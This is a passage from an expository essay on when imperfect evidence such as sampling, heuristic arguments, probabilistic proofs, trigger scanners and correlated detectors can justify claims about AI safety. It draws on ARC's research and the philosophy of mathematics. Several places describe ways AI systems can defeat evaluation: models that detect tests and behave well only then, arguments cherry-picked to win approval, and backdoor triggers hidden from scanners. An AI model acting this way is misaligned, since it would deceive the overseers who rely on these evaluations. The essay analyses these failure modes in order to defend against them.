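The Center's researchers conjecture that this kind of estimation can always do at least as well as sampling if someone supplies the right explanation of the network. They call this the matching sampling principle. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$, where $c$ sets the question and $x$ is a random input. For every type of network, there should be an estimator $G$ such that, for every $\theta$, there is an explanation $\pi$ no longer than a fixed multiple of $\theta$. For every $\varepsilon$, the estimator must then meet three requirements:

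1. It takes no more time than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
2. Its error is no larger than the error of sampling with that many runs:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

3. It is "mechanistic".

The question $c$ is chosen at random so that the same explanation has to work for many different questions. If there were only one question, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

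An example shows why this might be true. Suppose a circuit with 100 inputs outputs TRUE 49% of the time, while a simple heuristic argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference, which is too big to be a coincidence if the circuit has no structure. Several gates may share an input, which the explanation can include. Or it may be that only the first ten inputs matter, and TRUE happens to be slightly less common among their 1,024 combinations. The explanation can then list those ten inputs, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations, which takes less computation than sampling.

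The principle is limited to matching sampling because some networks may have no useful structure. The Center hopes that a method that can match sampling in every case will do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. Its researchers report methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems with random components, such as estimating how much of a sphere lies on the chosen side of every plane in a large random set. The full conjecture goes much further. Wu and colleagues point out that it would let someone estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

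Nobody has a formal definition of "mechanistic". The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen, whether in the whole network or in any part of it.

An example from number theory illustrates the rule. Suppose we want the average score of the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeated factors, and −1 if it has an odd number. If we check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 200, sampling gives an estimate of $200/1{,}000 = 0.2$. In a mechanistic estimate, we instead presume that each unchecked score is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and that the checked scores give no evidence about the others. The estimate is then $200/2^{30}$, or about 0.0000002.

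The mechanistic estimate assumes that the scores average out to zero and that they are unrelated. The post describes the first assumption as proved and the second as something that would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers. The hypothesis implies only that the total of the scores stays about as small as it would for independent coin flips. This is weaker than independence, but it is enough for an estimate close to zero.

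The main reason for the rule is deception. A model that recognises tests can behave well on every input an evaluator tries, and the evaluator would then wrongly infer from those samples that it also behaves well in real use. A mechanistic estimate doesn't rely on the model's observed behaviour, so the model can't improve the estimate just by behaving well during tests.

Mechanistic analysis can't replace sampling entirely, because a network's weights don't show how many people ask for help with homework. The Alignment Research Center accepts samples as evidence about users, since nobody has optimised the world to fool the evaluator, and calls for mechanistic analysis only of the model itself. This division seems reasonable for ordinary users, but it is weaker when attackers choose their requests to exploit the model.

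### Nobody has formalised good heuristic reasoning

A proof checker can reject every invalid proof because mathematicians have agreed on exact rules, but heuristic arguments have no such rules yet. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, including respecting proofs, ignoring irrelevant arguments, and giving the same answer whatever order the arguments come in. They knew of no estimator with all six, and their own best candidate sometimes produced probabilities below 0 or above 1.

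They deliberately left out a seventh property, that every valid argument should improve the estimate. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each either +1 or −1, and we know nothing else about them. The best estimate of their sum is 0. If someone proves that $A = 1$, we raise the estimate to 1. But if $B$ and $C$ both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, and a correct proof has made our estimate worse. This is harmless when it happens by chance. But someone who chooses which true facts to reveal could usually push the estimate in any direction they like. That is a serious problem if an AI chooses the arguments to win approval.

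In 2024 researchers at the Center tried to base the rules on a simpler idea, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could tell that its estimate was too low, it should already have raised the estimate. In symbols, for a quantity $Y$ and an argument $\pi$,

$$G\big(Y - G(Y \mid \pi) \,\big|\, \pi\big) = 0.$$

The condition is appealing, but it was hard to tell whether a given estimator satisfied stronger versions of it. The researchers then considered a requirement that is easier to test, that the estimator's errors average to zero over a chosen set of problems. They found obstacles to building such an estimator for two of the problems they studied.

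The matching sampling principle partly avoids this difficulty and is a better research target, because people can compare an algorithm with sampling without agreeing on what makes a heuristic argument valid. But it still doesn't give an auditor a way to decide whether to accept a particular argument about a particular model.

### Can anyone find the explanations?

An auditor can't use an explanation that nobody can find. David Matolcsi, who used to work at the Alignment Research Center, has argued that explanations may well exist but be impossible to find. He makes this argument in a sequence of posts on obstacles to the Center's programme, and the Center includes the posts in its list of publications.

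The Center responds with a stronger version of the principle, in which a second program builds the explanation while the network trains. Building the explanation should take at most a fixed multiple of the computation used for training. If it took the same amount, explaining a model would double the total computation, which might be acceptable for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

Watching the training is important because the finished weights may be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals more than running it would. If training or an attacker scrambled a network in this way, studying the weights would not help, but a record of how the network's structure arose might still reveal that structure. Watching the training helps developers who train their own models. It does little for customers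 who download a model from a stranger, and they are the most exposed to planted backdoors.

There are few results so far. The Alignment Research Center says it does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and passing it to an estimator, and calls continued failure "a huge red flag". Its most advanced work on training concerns networks with one very wide hidden layer and only the second set of weights trained. Even there, its researchers don't expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work, because the largest cumulants may be of high order.

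Paul Christiano returned to lead the Center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says that good explanations very likely exist, but he puts the chance that people can find them for neural networks at "less than 50-50". In support of that possibility, he argues that mathematicians who discover a surprising pattern by hand can usually explain it by hand too, so a training procedure that discovers complicated behaviour might have an equally powerful counterpart that explains it. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

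### Knowing when to stop looking

Someone who finds an explanation still has to judge whether it leaves out anything important. The Center hopes that a thorough search for structure will give confidence that it doesn't, but the Sudoku estimate of 15,218 shows that an argument can account for some real structure and still be very wrong.

Surprise accounting offers a partial test of whether an explanation can be improved. If the explanation's total surprise matches the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better one. This works for the small circuit because its designer knows how he built it. He chose the top half at random, copied and negated it, and joined the halves with an OR gate. For a large network, somebody would have to measure the amount of selection that training applied to the behaviour, and nobody has shown how to do this in practice.

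Sampling can also catch some mistakes in heuristic arguments. If an argument predicts that something happens once in 100 requests, a few thousand requests will show whether the prediction is badly wrong. Accurate predictions of many common events are some evidence that the method also works on rare ones, but a relation that matters only in rare cases could still go unnoticed.

In the example of the three conditions at the start, a clean test of 10,000 requests cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-18}$ from one of $10^{-6}$, because either would almost certainly give that result. Ten million requests, however, would include about ten in which the first condition holds. If the second condition also held in all ten, an engineer would see the link long before it caused a catastrophe. This check works only if the engineer already knows which conditions to watch, and if the link appears in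 ordinary requests as well as in those an attacker would send.

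## Can a method without a guarantee produce knowledge?

Mathematicians don't normally say they know a theorem until somebody has proved it, so it is easy to see in mathematics what a method without a guarantee lacks. For example, the Miller–Rabin test, which software uses to find large primes for encryption, can wrongly classify a number as prime, but a theorem limits how often this happens.

To test an odd number $n$, write $n - 1 = 2^s d$ with $d$ odd, pick a random base $a$ between 1 and $n-1$, and calculate the remainders of

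$$a^d,\quad a^{2d},\quad a^{4d},\quad \ldots,\quad a^{2^{s-1}d}$$

after division by $n$. If $n$ is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is $n-1$. A base for which neither happens is a "witness". It proves that $n$ is composite (has smaller factors) without revealing the factors. For $n = 21$, $d$ is 5 and $s$ is 2, and base 2 gives the remainders 11 and 16, so 21 is composite.

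A composite number can pass the Miller–Rabin primality test by luck. For example, 2,047 (23 × 89) passes with base 2 but fails with base 3. Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that any odd composite number fails with at least three quarters of the bases. It therefore passes one round with a randomly chosen base with probability at most 1/4, and 40 independent rounds with probability at most $4^{-40}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-25}$.

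This is the chance that a composite number passes. The chance that a number that has passed is composite also depends on the base rate, as it does for trigger scanners. Only about one in 710 numbers near $2^{1024}$ is prime, so the odds against a random one being prime are about 709 to 1. But each round a number passes multiplies its odds of being prime by at least four, so five extra rounds are enough to offset the low base rate. Easwaran (2009) points out in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* that the test can quickly convince even a mathematician who at first thought the number very unlikely to be prime.

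### Why mathematicians still ask for a proof

The philosopher Don Fallis argued in a 1997 article that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason (one to do with truth and knowledge) to reject such tests. He knew that a tiny error rate was not enough to show this, and explained in *Probabilistic proofs*, a post to a mailing list, that he also had to show that ordinary proofs have no other epistemic benefit that the tests lack. Easwaran summarises how Fallis dealt with the main candidates for such a benefit.

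Even an accepted proof may not provide certainty. Dozens of mathematicians wrote the proof that classifies finite simple groups, which are basic building blocks in algebra. It runs to around 10,000 pages and almost certainly contains some invalid steps. Experts have good reason to think they could repair these, but their confidence hardly reaches a billion to one.

A proof guarantees its conclusion if nobody made a mistake, while a perfectly executed random test can still give a wrong result by chance. But mathematicians also accept proofs with gaps. Kurt Gödel only sketched the argument for his second incompleteness theorem, and nobody published a full proof for decades. Mathematicians also don't insist on understanding why a theorem is true, since they accept many proofs that explain very little.

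After 40 rounds of testing, an error is far less likely to come from bad luck than from a bug, a poor source of random numbers or a memory fault. Bugs and memory faults can also spoil a computer-assisted proof. Fallis, in *More on probabilistic proofs*, was inclined to think that statements confirmed by probabilistic tests belong in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

Easwaran concedes all this but offers another reason to prefer proofs, which he calls transferability. A competent reader can be convinced by the steps of a proof without trusting its author. The record of a Miller–Rabin test doesn't allow this. The composite number 2,047 passes with 242 of the 2,046 possible bases, so a dishonest author could list 40 of those, and every calculation on the list would be correct. The list is evidence that the number is prime only if the author chose the bases at random, and a reader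 can't tell that from the list.

A suspicious reader can rerun the test with her own random numbers, and Jeffrey Jackson replied in 2009 that randomised arguments are transferable. But a reader who reruns the test gathers new evidence instead of checking the author's. Easwaran also says that transferability matters to a community. Its absence gives the person who ran the test no reason to doubt the result.

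This difference matters for AI because developers usually hold most of the evidence about their own systems. A regulator can check a proof log, but a regulator who receives three million harmless replies has to either trust that the developer drew the requests at random and reported every failure, or draw a new sample.

### Pólya's conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis

The Miller–Rabin test at least has a known error rate. Evidence from a run of successful instances usually has none, and sometimes it misleads.

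In 1919 George Pólya studied the scores used in the example of a mechanistic estimate, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Let $L(n)$ be the total of the scores up to $n$. Pólya found that $L(n) \le 0$ for every $n$ from 2 to 1,500 and conjectured that this holds for all $n \ge 2$. Baker (2024) considers this a particularly pure case of reasoning from instances, because Pólya seems to have had no other evidence.

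*A note on Pólya's observation concerning Liouville's function* (Brent and van de Lune, 2011) describes the later work on the conjecture. D. H. Lehmer extended the check to 600,000 in 1956. Two years later C. B. Haselgrove proved the conjecture false without finding a counterexample. M. Tanaka found the smallest counterexample, $n = 906{,}150{,}257$, in 1980.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function,

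$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots,$$

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers for which this sum has no finite value. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that every zero of the function with a real part between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeros encode information about how the prime numbers are distributed. Computers had confirmed the hypothesis for more than 12.3 trillion zeros by the time of Farmer (2022), in *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis*. It was finally proved in November 2026.

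The Riemann hypothesis had passed far more checks beforehand than the other conjecture, but that is weaker evidence than it looks. Farmer cites Andrew Odlyzko's warning that the zeta function's true behavior was unlikely to appear until a quantity called $S(t)$ was routinely over 100. $S(t)$ measures how far the number of zeros up to height $t$ departs from a smooth formula. It grows extremely slowly, and the largest value anyone had calculated was 3.345.

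But numbers aren't interchangeable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* traces this point to Gottlob Frege, who noted that a number's place in the series affects its properties in a way that an object's place in space does not. Every number anyone has checked is also small compared with nearly all the others. For example, a standard logarithmic estimate of the number of primes below $n$ is too high for small $n$ but eventually becomes too low. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, this happens below about $8 \times 10^{370}$.

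The best reason for treating the two conjectures differently came from theory. $L(n)$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$ behaves roughly like a sum of waves around a negative average, with one wave for each pair of zeros of the zeta function. The waves usually cancel enough to keep the total negative. Albert Ingham showed in 1942 that Pólya's conjecture could be true only if the heights of the zeros satisfied exact arithmetical relations, which nobody had a good reason to expect. Without such relations, enough waves eventually line up to push the total above zero. Mathematicians had this reason for doubt 14 years before Lehmer's check, and his 600,000 successes did little to remove it.

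The Riemann hypothesis had theoretical support. *Three Lectures on the Riemann Zeta-Function* lists proofs that certain regions contain no zeros, limits on how many zeros could be off the critical line, and proofs of analogous hypotheses for other zeta functions. Easwaran adds that the hypothesis explained and unified many results. The case was still not conclusive. In *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis*, Aleksandar Ivić called the numerical evidence perhaps the most important concrete reason to believe the hypothesis, but warned against relying on such evidence in this field. Farmer answered the published arguments for doubt but did not claim to show that the hypothesis was true.

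Checking small cases can give stronger evidence when theory suggests that those cases are the most likely to fail. By 2014 computers had checked Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, up to $4 \times 10^{18}$. Larger even numbers tend to have more such sums, and those around 100,000 already have at least 500. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that checking small numbers is therefore biased against the conjecture, so its success there counts for more.

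### When does passing a test count?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has a general rule for such cases, the severity requirement. Under this rule, passing a test supports a claim only if failure would have been probable had the claim been false.

Suppose a developer claims that a chatbot gives dangerous replies to fewer than one in 1,000 requests, and a test of 100 random requests finds none. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the test would still have found none 90% of the time, so the result hardly supports the claim. It does support the weaker claim that the rate is below 3%, because a test of a chatbot with a 3% rate would have found at least one dangerous reply 95% of the time.

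By this standard, 40 rounds of Miller–Rabin are an extremely severe test, but Lehmer's check was not, because the conjecture could easily have been false with no counterexample up to 600,000.

A test's severity can depend on how the claim is false. A scanner might catch nearly every trigger that researchers plant with poisoned data but miss every trigger hidden with cryptography. An auditor who writes "if this model had a trigger, we would probably have found it" should therefore say what kind of trigger she means.

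The severity requirement also leaves out base rates. If a scanner has a false-positive rate of 1%, it would leave a model without a trigger unflagged 99% of the time, so a flag meets the requirement for the claim that the model has a trigger. But if triggers are rare enough, most flags are still false alarms. Mayo objects to treating the share of flagged models that have a trigger as the probability that a particular flagged model has one. That may be right as an account of what a single test shows, but an auditor with a thousand flagged models to investigate can't ignore that most of them are probably clean.

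### A proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

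No expert can sit down and become convinced by considering each step, so in practice the proof is not transferable in Easwaran's sense. But nobody has to trust Alpöge or Claude either. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers established four things within about a day:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
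2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported this and obtained the same raw proof.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is that exact statement. Two independent tools confirmed the match.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in different programming languages.

Two of the checkers come with proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The volunteers ran the checkers on an exported copy that could not execute any malicious code hidden in the original. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, replayed all 175,187 modules through Lean's own checker without a rejection. An independent checker finished checking the full export in about 28 minutes.

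The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, when asking whether a mathematician's knowledge of the Riemann hypothesis is deductive, we separate the method, which may be purely deductive, from people's access to its result, which may not be. Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that knowledge based on computer proofs is essentially empirical. His example was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match.

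If a mathematician now believes the Riemann hypothesis, she is relying on the computers having worked properly, and her evidence for that is inductive. It would be very odd to conclude that she doesn't know the hypothesis is true. And if she does know it, people can know things that their own evidence doesn't guarantee.

### Reliabilism

Reliabilism is a theory of how a method without a guarantee could produce knowledge. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to understand why the process is reliable. For example, people could justifiably trust their eyes long before anyone knew how vision works.

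Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). A simulation may take so many steps that no human could follow them all, but they argue that scientists can still be justified in believing its results. Their view, computational reliabilism, recognises four grounds for trust:

- **Verification and validation.** Does the program solve its equations correctly, and do the results agree with measurements?
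- **Robustness.** Do other models with different assumptions give the same result?
- **Track record.** How often have similar methods succeeded and failed?
- **Expert knowledge.** Do people who understand the subject and the method have good reasons for how they built and used it?

In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends the view to algorithms more generally, including machine learning. He argues that people can be justified in relying on an algorithm's output even if they cannot see how the algorithm reached it.

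This view does not justify trusting every opaque program. The Lean checkers do well on all four grounds. A deception probe that scores well on prompted lies but poorly on trained lies does badly on robustness, and it has hardly any track record on lies that arose naturally. Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence when they share code, as with the two verifiers that had the same pooling bug.

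The main difficulty is deciding what counts as the same process. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this objection against reliabilism in 1998, and it is a particular problem for anyone who relies on measured error rates. Suppose researchers run a trigger scanner on 1,000 clean models, 40 of which had extra training in French. It wrongly flags ten models, eight of them from the French group. The scanner then flags a new model that also had extra training in French. The probabilities in the table assume that the scanner has 95% sensitivity and that one model in 100 has a trigger.

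| Reference class | False alarms | False-positive rate | Probability that the flagged model has a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean models | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 49% |
| Clean models with extra French training | 8 of 40 | 20% | 5% |

The new model belongs to both classes, and the scanner did the same thing whichever class the auditor uses. The narrower class seems more relevant, but it has fewer cases. With eight false alarms among 40 models, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 36%. If the auditor also requires the same developer and base model, there may be no cases left. An auditor who chooses the class after seeing the result could defend almost any conclusion.

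Even primality tests can have this problem. An older, simpler test only checks whether $a^{n-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$, for some base $a$. It is rarely wrong about large random numbers, but some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass with every base that shares no factor with them. The smallest is 561. A low average error rate therefore doesn't protect someone whose opponent chose the number.

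The Miller–Rabin test avoids the problem because Rabin's bound holds for every odd composite number separately. The tester chooses the bases at random, so it doesn't matter where the number came from. No comparable theorem covers trigger scanners, so an auditor has to argue for a reference class on other grounds, such as what makes the scanner fail. The objection means that "this scanner is reliable" is incomplete until someone adds "for models of this kind", but it doesn't show that reliability is irrelevant to knowledge.

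### Is a clean scan like a lottery ticket?

Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing, which is higher than the accuracy of almost any scanner. Yet most philosophers deny that a ticket holder knows she will lose. If she knew, she could say so without qualification and would have no reason to keep the ticket until the draw.

Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, quotes an example from Keith DeRose of a lottery that may have no winner. A billionaire gives numbered tickets to a million people and draws one of 100 million numbers. There is a 99% chance that nobody wins, but a ticket holder still doesn't seem to know that she has lost.

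One answer is that knowledge has to track the facts, meaning roughly that the person would not hold the belief if it were false. The ticket holder fails this condition because she would have the same evidence if her ticket were the winner. A scan's result, however, depends on the model, so the scan would probably have detected a familiar kind of trigger. Easwaran makes a similar point in favour of the Miller–Rabin test.

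This condition separates good scans from bad ones quite well. If one model in 1,000 has a trigger, an auditor can be 99.9% confident that a model is clean without scanning it, but she is then in the ticket holder's position. A clean result from a scanner with 95% sensitivity raises her confidence to 99.995% and makes her belief depend on the model itself. But a clean scan doesn't improve her position if the only serious worry is a backdoor that the scanner can't detect.

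Hamami argues that tracking is not enough for knowledge. In his example, either all the balls in an urn are white or more than three quarters are black. Someone draws 40 balls, putting each one back, and all are white. Hamami thinks she still doesn't know that the next ball will not be black, and that someone who runs the Miller–Rabin test is in the same position. If passing the test gave that person knowledge that $n$ is prime, they could deduce that an untried base was not a witness, and would then know the outcome of a lottery from probabilities alone.

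The same argument applies to a scan. If an auditor knows from a clean scan that a model has no trigger, she can deduce that this scan did not miss one, even though a miss would have looked the same to her.

This argument may prove too much. Someone who sees that a wall is red can deduce that it is not a white wall lit by a hidden red lamp, even though such a wall would look the same. Most people would still say she knows the wall's colour. Robert Nozick, who developed the tracking view, accepted that a person can know something without knowing everything that follows from it.

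Hamami also considers an answer from Sharon Ryan and John Pollock, on which the ticket holder lacks knowledge because she knows that some ticket will or may win, and this counts as counterevidence. Someone who uses Miller–Rabin likewise knows that some composite numbers will pass. But if the same reasoning applied to scanners, an auditor who had read about a scanner's error rate would have counterevidence, while a colleague who had never heard of any errors would not. The less informed auditor would then be in a better position to know, which can't be right.

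Martin Smith argues that a belief is justified only if its falsehood would need an explanation, given the evidence. A winning lottery ticket needs no explanation, because some number had to come up. Hamami points out that an error in the Miller–Rabin primality test needs none either, because the tester was just unlucky with the bases. But if several Lean checkers all accepted a false proof, something must have gone wrong, and that would need an explanation.

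Scanners are an awkward case for Smith. Many are deterministic, so a miss has a cause, such as a trigger that affects many neurons slightly instead of a few strongly. His condition could therefore favour a scanner that misses one trigger in 20 over a primality test with an error rate of $4^{-40}$. Anyone who has to act on the results should prefer the primality test. Explanations are still valuable, because engineers can improve a scanner if they find out why it missed a trigger.

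The lottery problem is therefore a better guide to when people will say "I know" than to when they should act. Hamami limits the conclusion to knowledge and allows that someone may rationally accept a mathematical statement on probabilistic evidence alone. Rational acceptance is enough to establish a property, because establishing one does not require certainty.

### Hume and the no-free-lunch theorems

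Error rates are useful only if past cases are a guide to new ones. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify this assumption without circular reasoning. Deduction can't justify it, because the future could differ from the past without contradiction. The past success of such inferences can't justify it either, because expecting that success to continue relies on the same assumption.

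Karl Popper based his account of science on the fact that tests can refute a universal claim but not prove it. One white raven refutes "all ravens are black", however many black ones people have seen. Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe Imre Lakatos's qualification that refutations are also uncertain, because observations depend on instruments that may be faulty. The judge in a chatbot test is one such instrument.

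Popper's approach is also not enough for someone deciding whether to release a model. She wants to know whether a claim that has survived testing will still hold next month, and the lack of a refutation so far gives her no reason to expect that it will unless she makes some inductive assumption.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, look like a mathematical version of Hume's problem. Suppose a detector uses three yes-or-no signs, which have eight possible combinations. Labelled examples show which of the first seven combinations go with a trigger. Both possible labels for the eighth fit those examples, and if we give them equal weight, any prediction is right half the time. More generally, averaged over every possible way of labelling the cases, every learning method does only as well as guessing on cases it has not seen.

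In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021), Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald reply that the theorems treat a learning algorithm as something that turns data alone into predictions. Many standard algorithms also require the user to supply a model, which here means a set of candidate rules that embodies assumptions about the problem. Such an algorithm can be justified relative to that model.

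For example, suppose a researcher has 1,000 candidate probes for detecting lies and tests them all on $n = 10{,}000$ labelled replies drawn independently from some distribution. With 95% probability, every probe's measured error rate is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \times 1{,}000 / 0.05)}{2n}} \approx 0.023$$

of its true error rate on that distribution. The probe with the lowest measured error is therefore at most 4.6 percentage points worse than the best of the 1,000. This is a theorem, and it gives the researcher a good reason to choose that probe over the others. It doesn't show that any of the 1,000 is good, or that the suspect model's lies come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

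Sterkenburg and Grünwald's reply makes the assumptions explicit so that people can examine them, though it does not solve Hume's problem. For instance, researchers can test whether a probe still works on another company's models and narrow their claims if it doesn't. Such checks are more reassuring about accidental differences between models than about deliberate ones, because an attacker who knows which signs a scanner uses can build a model that lacks them.

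## How is imperfect evidence combined and judged sufficient?

An auditor who doesn't fully trust one detector can run a second. Suppose two trigger scanners each miss 10% of the models that contain a trigger. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same model only 1% of the time. But detectors often miss the same cases. If their miss rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, then

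$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study pairs of language models that accept the same false claim. With a correlation of 0.5, the two scanners both miss $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 0.055$, or 5.5%, of triggers, so the second scanner catches fewer than half of the triggers that the first missed.

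A shared blind spot can produce these numbers. Suppose one trigger in 19 is of a kind that neither scanner can detect, and each scanner independently misses 5% of the others. Each scanner then misses 10% overall, and 5.5% of triggers get past both. More scanners with the same blind spot could not bring the joint miss rate below one in 19, or about 5.3%.

Correlation matters even more for very accurate detectors. Two scanners that each miss 1% of triggers would both miss about one in 200 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5, compared with one in 10,000 if their misses were independent. The second scanner also adds false alarms. If each scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean models and the auditor investigates every model that either one flags, she could investigate nearly 2% of clean models.

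### Why detectors fail together

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper also cites a recent experiment in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs gained less than half the reliability it would have gained if the programs had failed independently.

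Different language models also make similar mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

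Shared training data is a plausible cause of correlated failures across systems, but the evidence is limited. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that systems trained on the same data often fail the same people, though sharing data did not fully explain the pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training methods and similar designs as possible explanations.

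Detectors can also share an assumption. Two of Cooney and colleagues' lie detectors used quite different signals, but both relied on thresholds set on ordinary conversations and did little better than chance on trained lies. Likewise, two scanners built by different companies would both miss a trigger that leaves activations looking normal if they both look for unusual activations.

### Measuring the overlap

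The simplest way to measure joint misses is to run both detectors on the same models with known triggers and count the triggers that neither finds. Supporting a joint miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence would take 299 independent examples without a joint miss. Multiplying the two separate miss rates takes fewer examples, but it assumes that the detectors' misses are independent, which the auditor needs to check.

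Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent votes. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. Kohli had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

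All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but Kohli's independence models predicted fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time; if the votes were independent, that figure would be 99.99%. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible readings. But shared difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

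Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave two models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because they have accepted the same false claim. Depending on the dataset, this check detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' yes-or-no answers, after a correction for their tendency to say yes. It can't detect cases in which both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, because those answers are consistent.

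Choosing models from different families did little to reduce joint errors. It lowered the average correlation between probes of one type from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type of probe, the share was slightly higher when the models came from different families. Each of these probes was wrong about a fifth of the time, so many of their joint errors would have occurred even without correlation. For detectors that weak, improving accuracy may matter more than adding variety. For the scanners that miss 10%, correlation accounts for most of the joint misses.

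### From evidence to a safety case

A safety case combines different kinds of evidence into one argument for a main claim, such as "this chatbot gives dangerous replies to fewer than one request in a million". The argument divides the main claim into narrower claims that together imply it. Each narrower claim rests on evidence, such as a test report, with an explanation of why the evidence supports it. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms.

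John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, proposed in the 2010s that confidence in such an argument should grow as people find reasons to doubt it and remove them. They divided these reasons into three kinds, which apply to the chatbot as follows:

- **Doubts about the claim.** A customer reports a dangerous reply. The developer can investigate how it happened.
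- **Doubts about the evidence.** Some of the three million test requests may never have reached the model. The developer can check the logs.
- **Doubts about the inference.** The judge may overlook dangerous replies. The developer can mix known examples into the test.

One proposal is to record how many of the identified doubts people have removed, for instance two out of three. The remaining doubt could still be the one that matters most. The count also leaves out any doubt that nobody thought of, so a short list may only mean that people didn't search thoroughly.

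Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set a more demanding standard in their approach, Assurance 2.0, which is close to what establishing a property requires. Each step in the argument should be deductive where possible, so that the uncertainty lies in the evidence and in stated assumptions. Reviewers should also be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. They can leave a doubt unresolved if its consequences are small enough, but they have to record it and explain why.

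### A risk report, step by step

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of the structure of a safety case. One part addresses the risk that a misaligned model, meaning one with harmful aims or tendencies its developer did not intend, could contribute to a catastrophe. That part makes eight numbered claims and lists its limitations.

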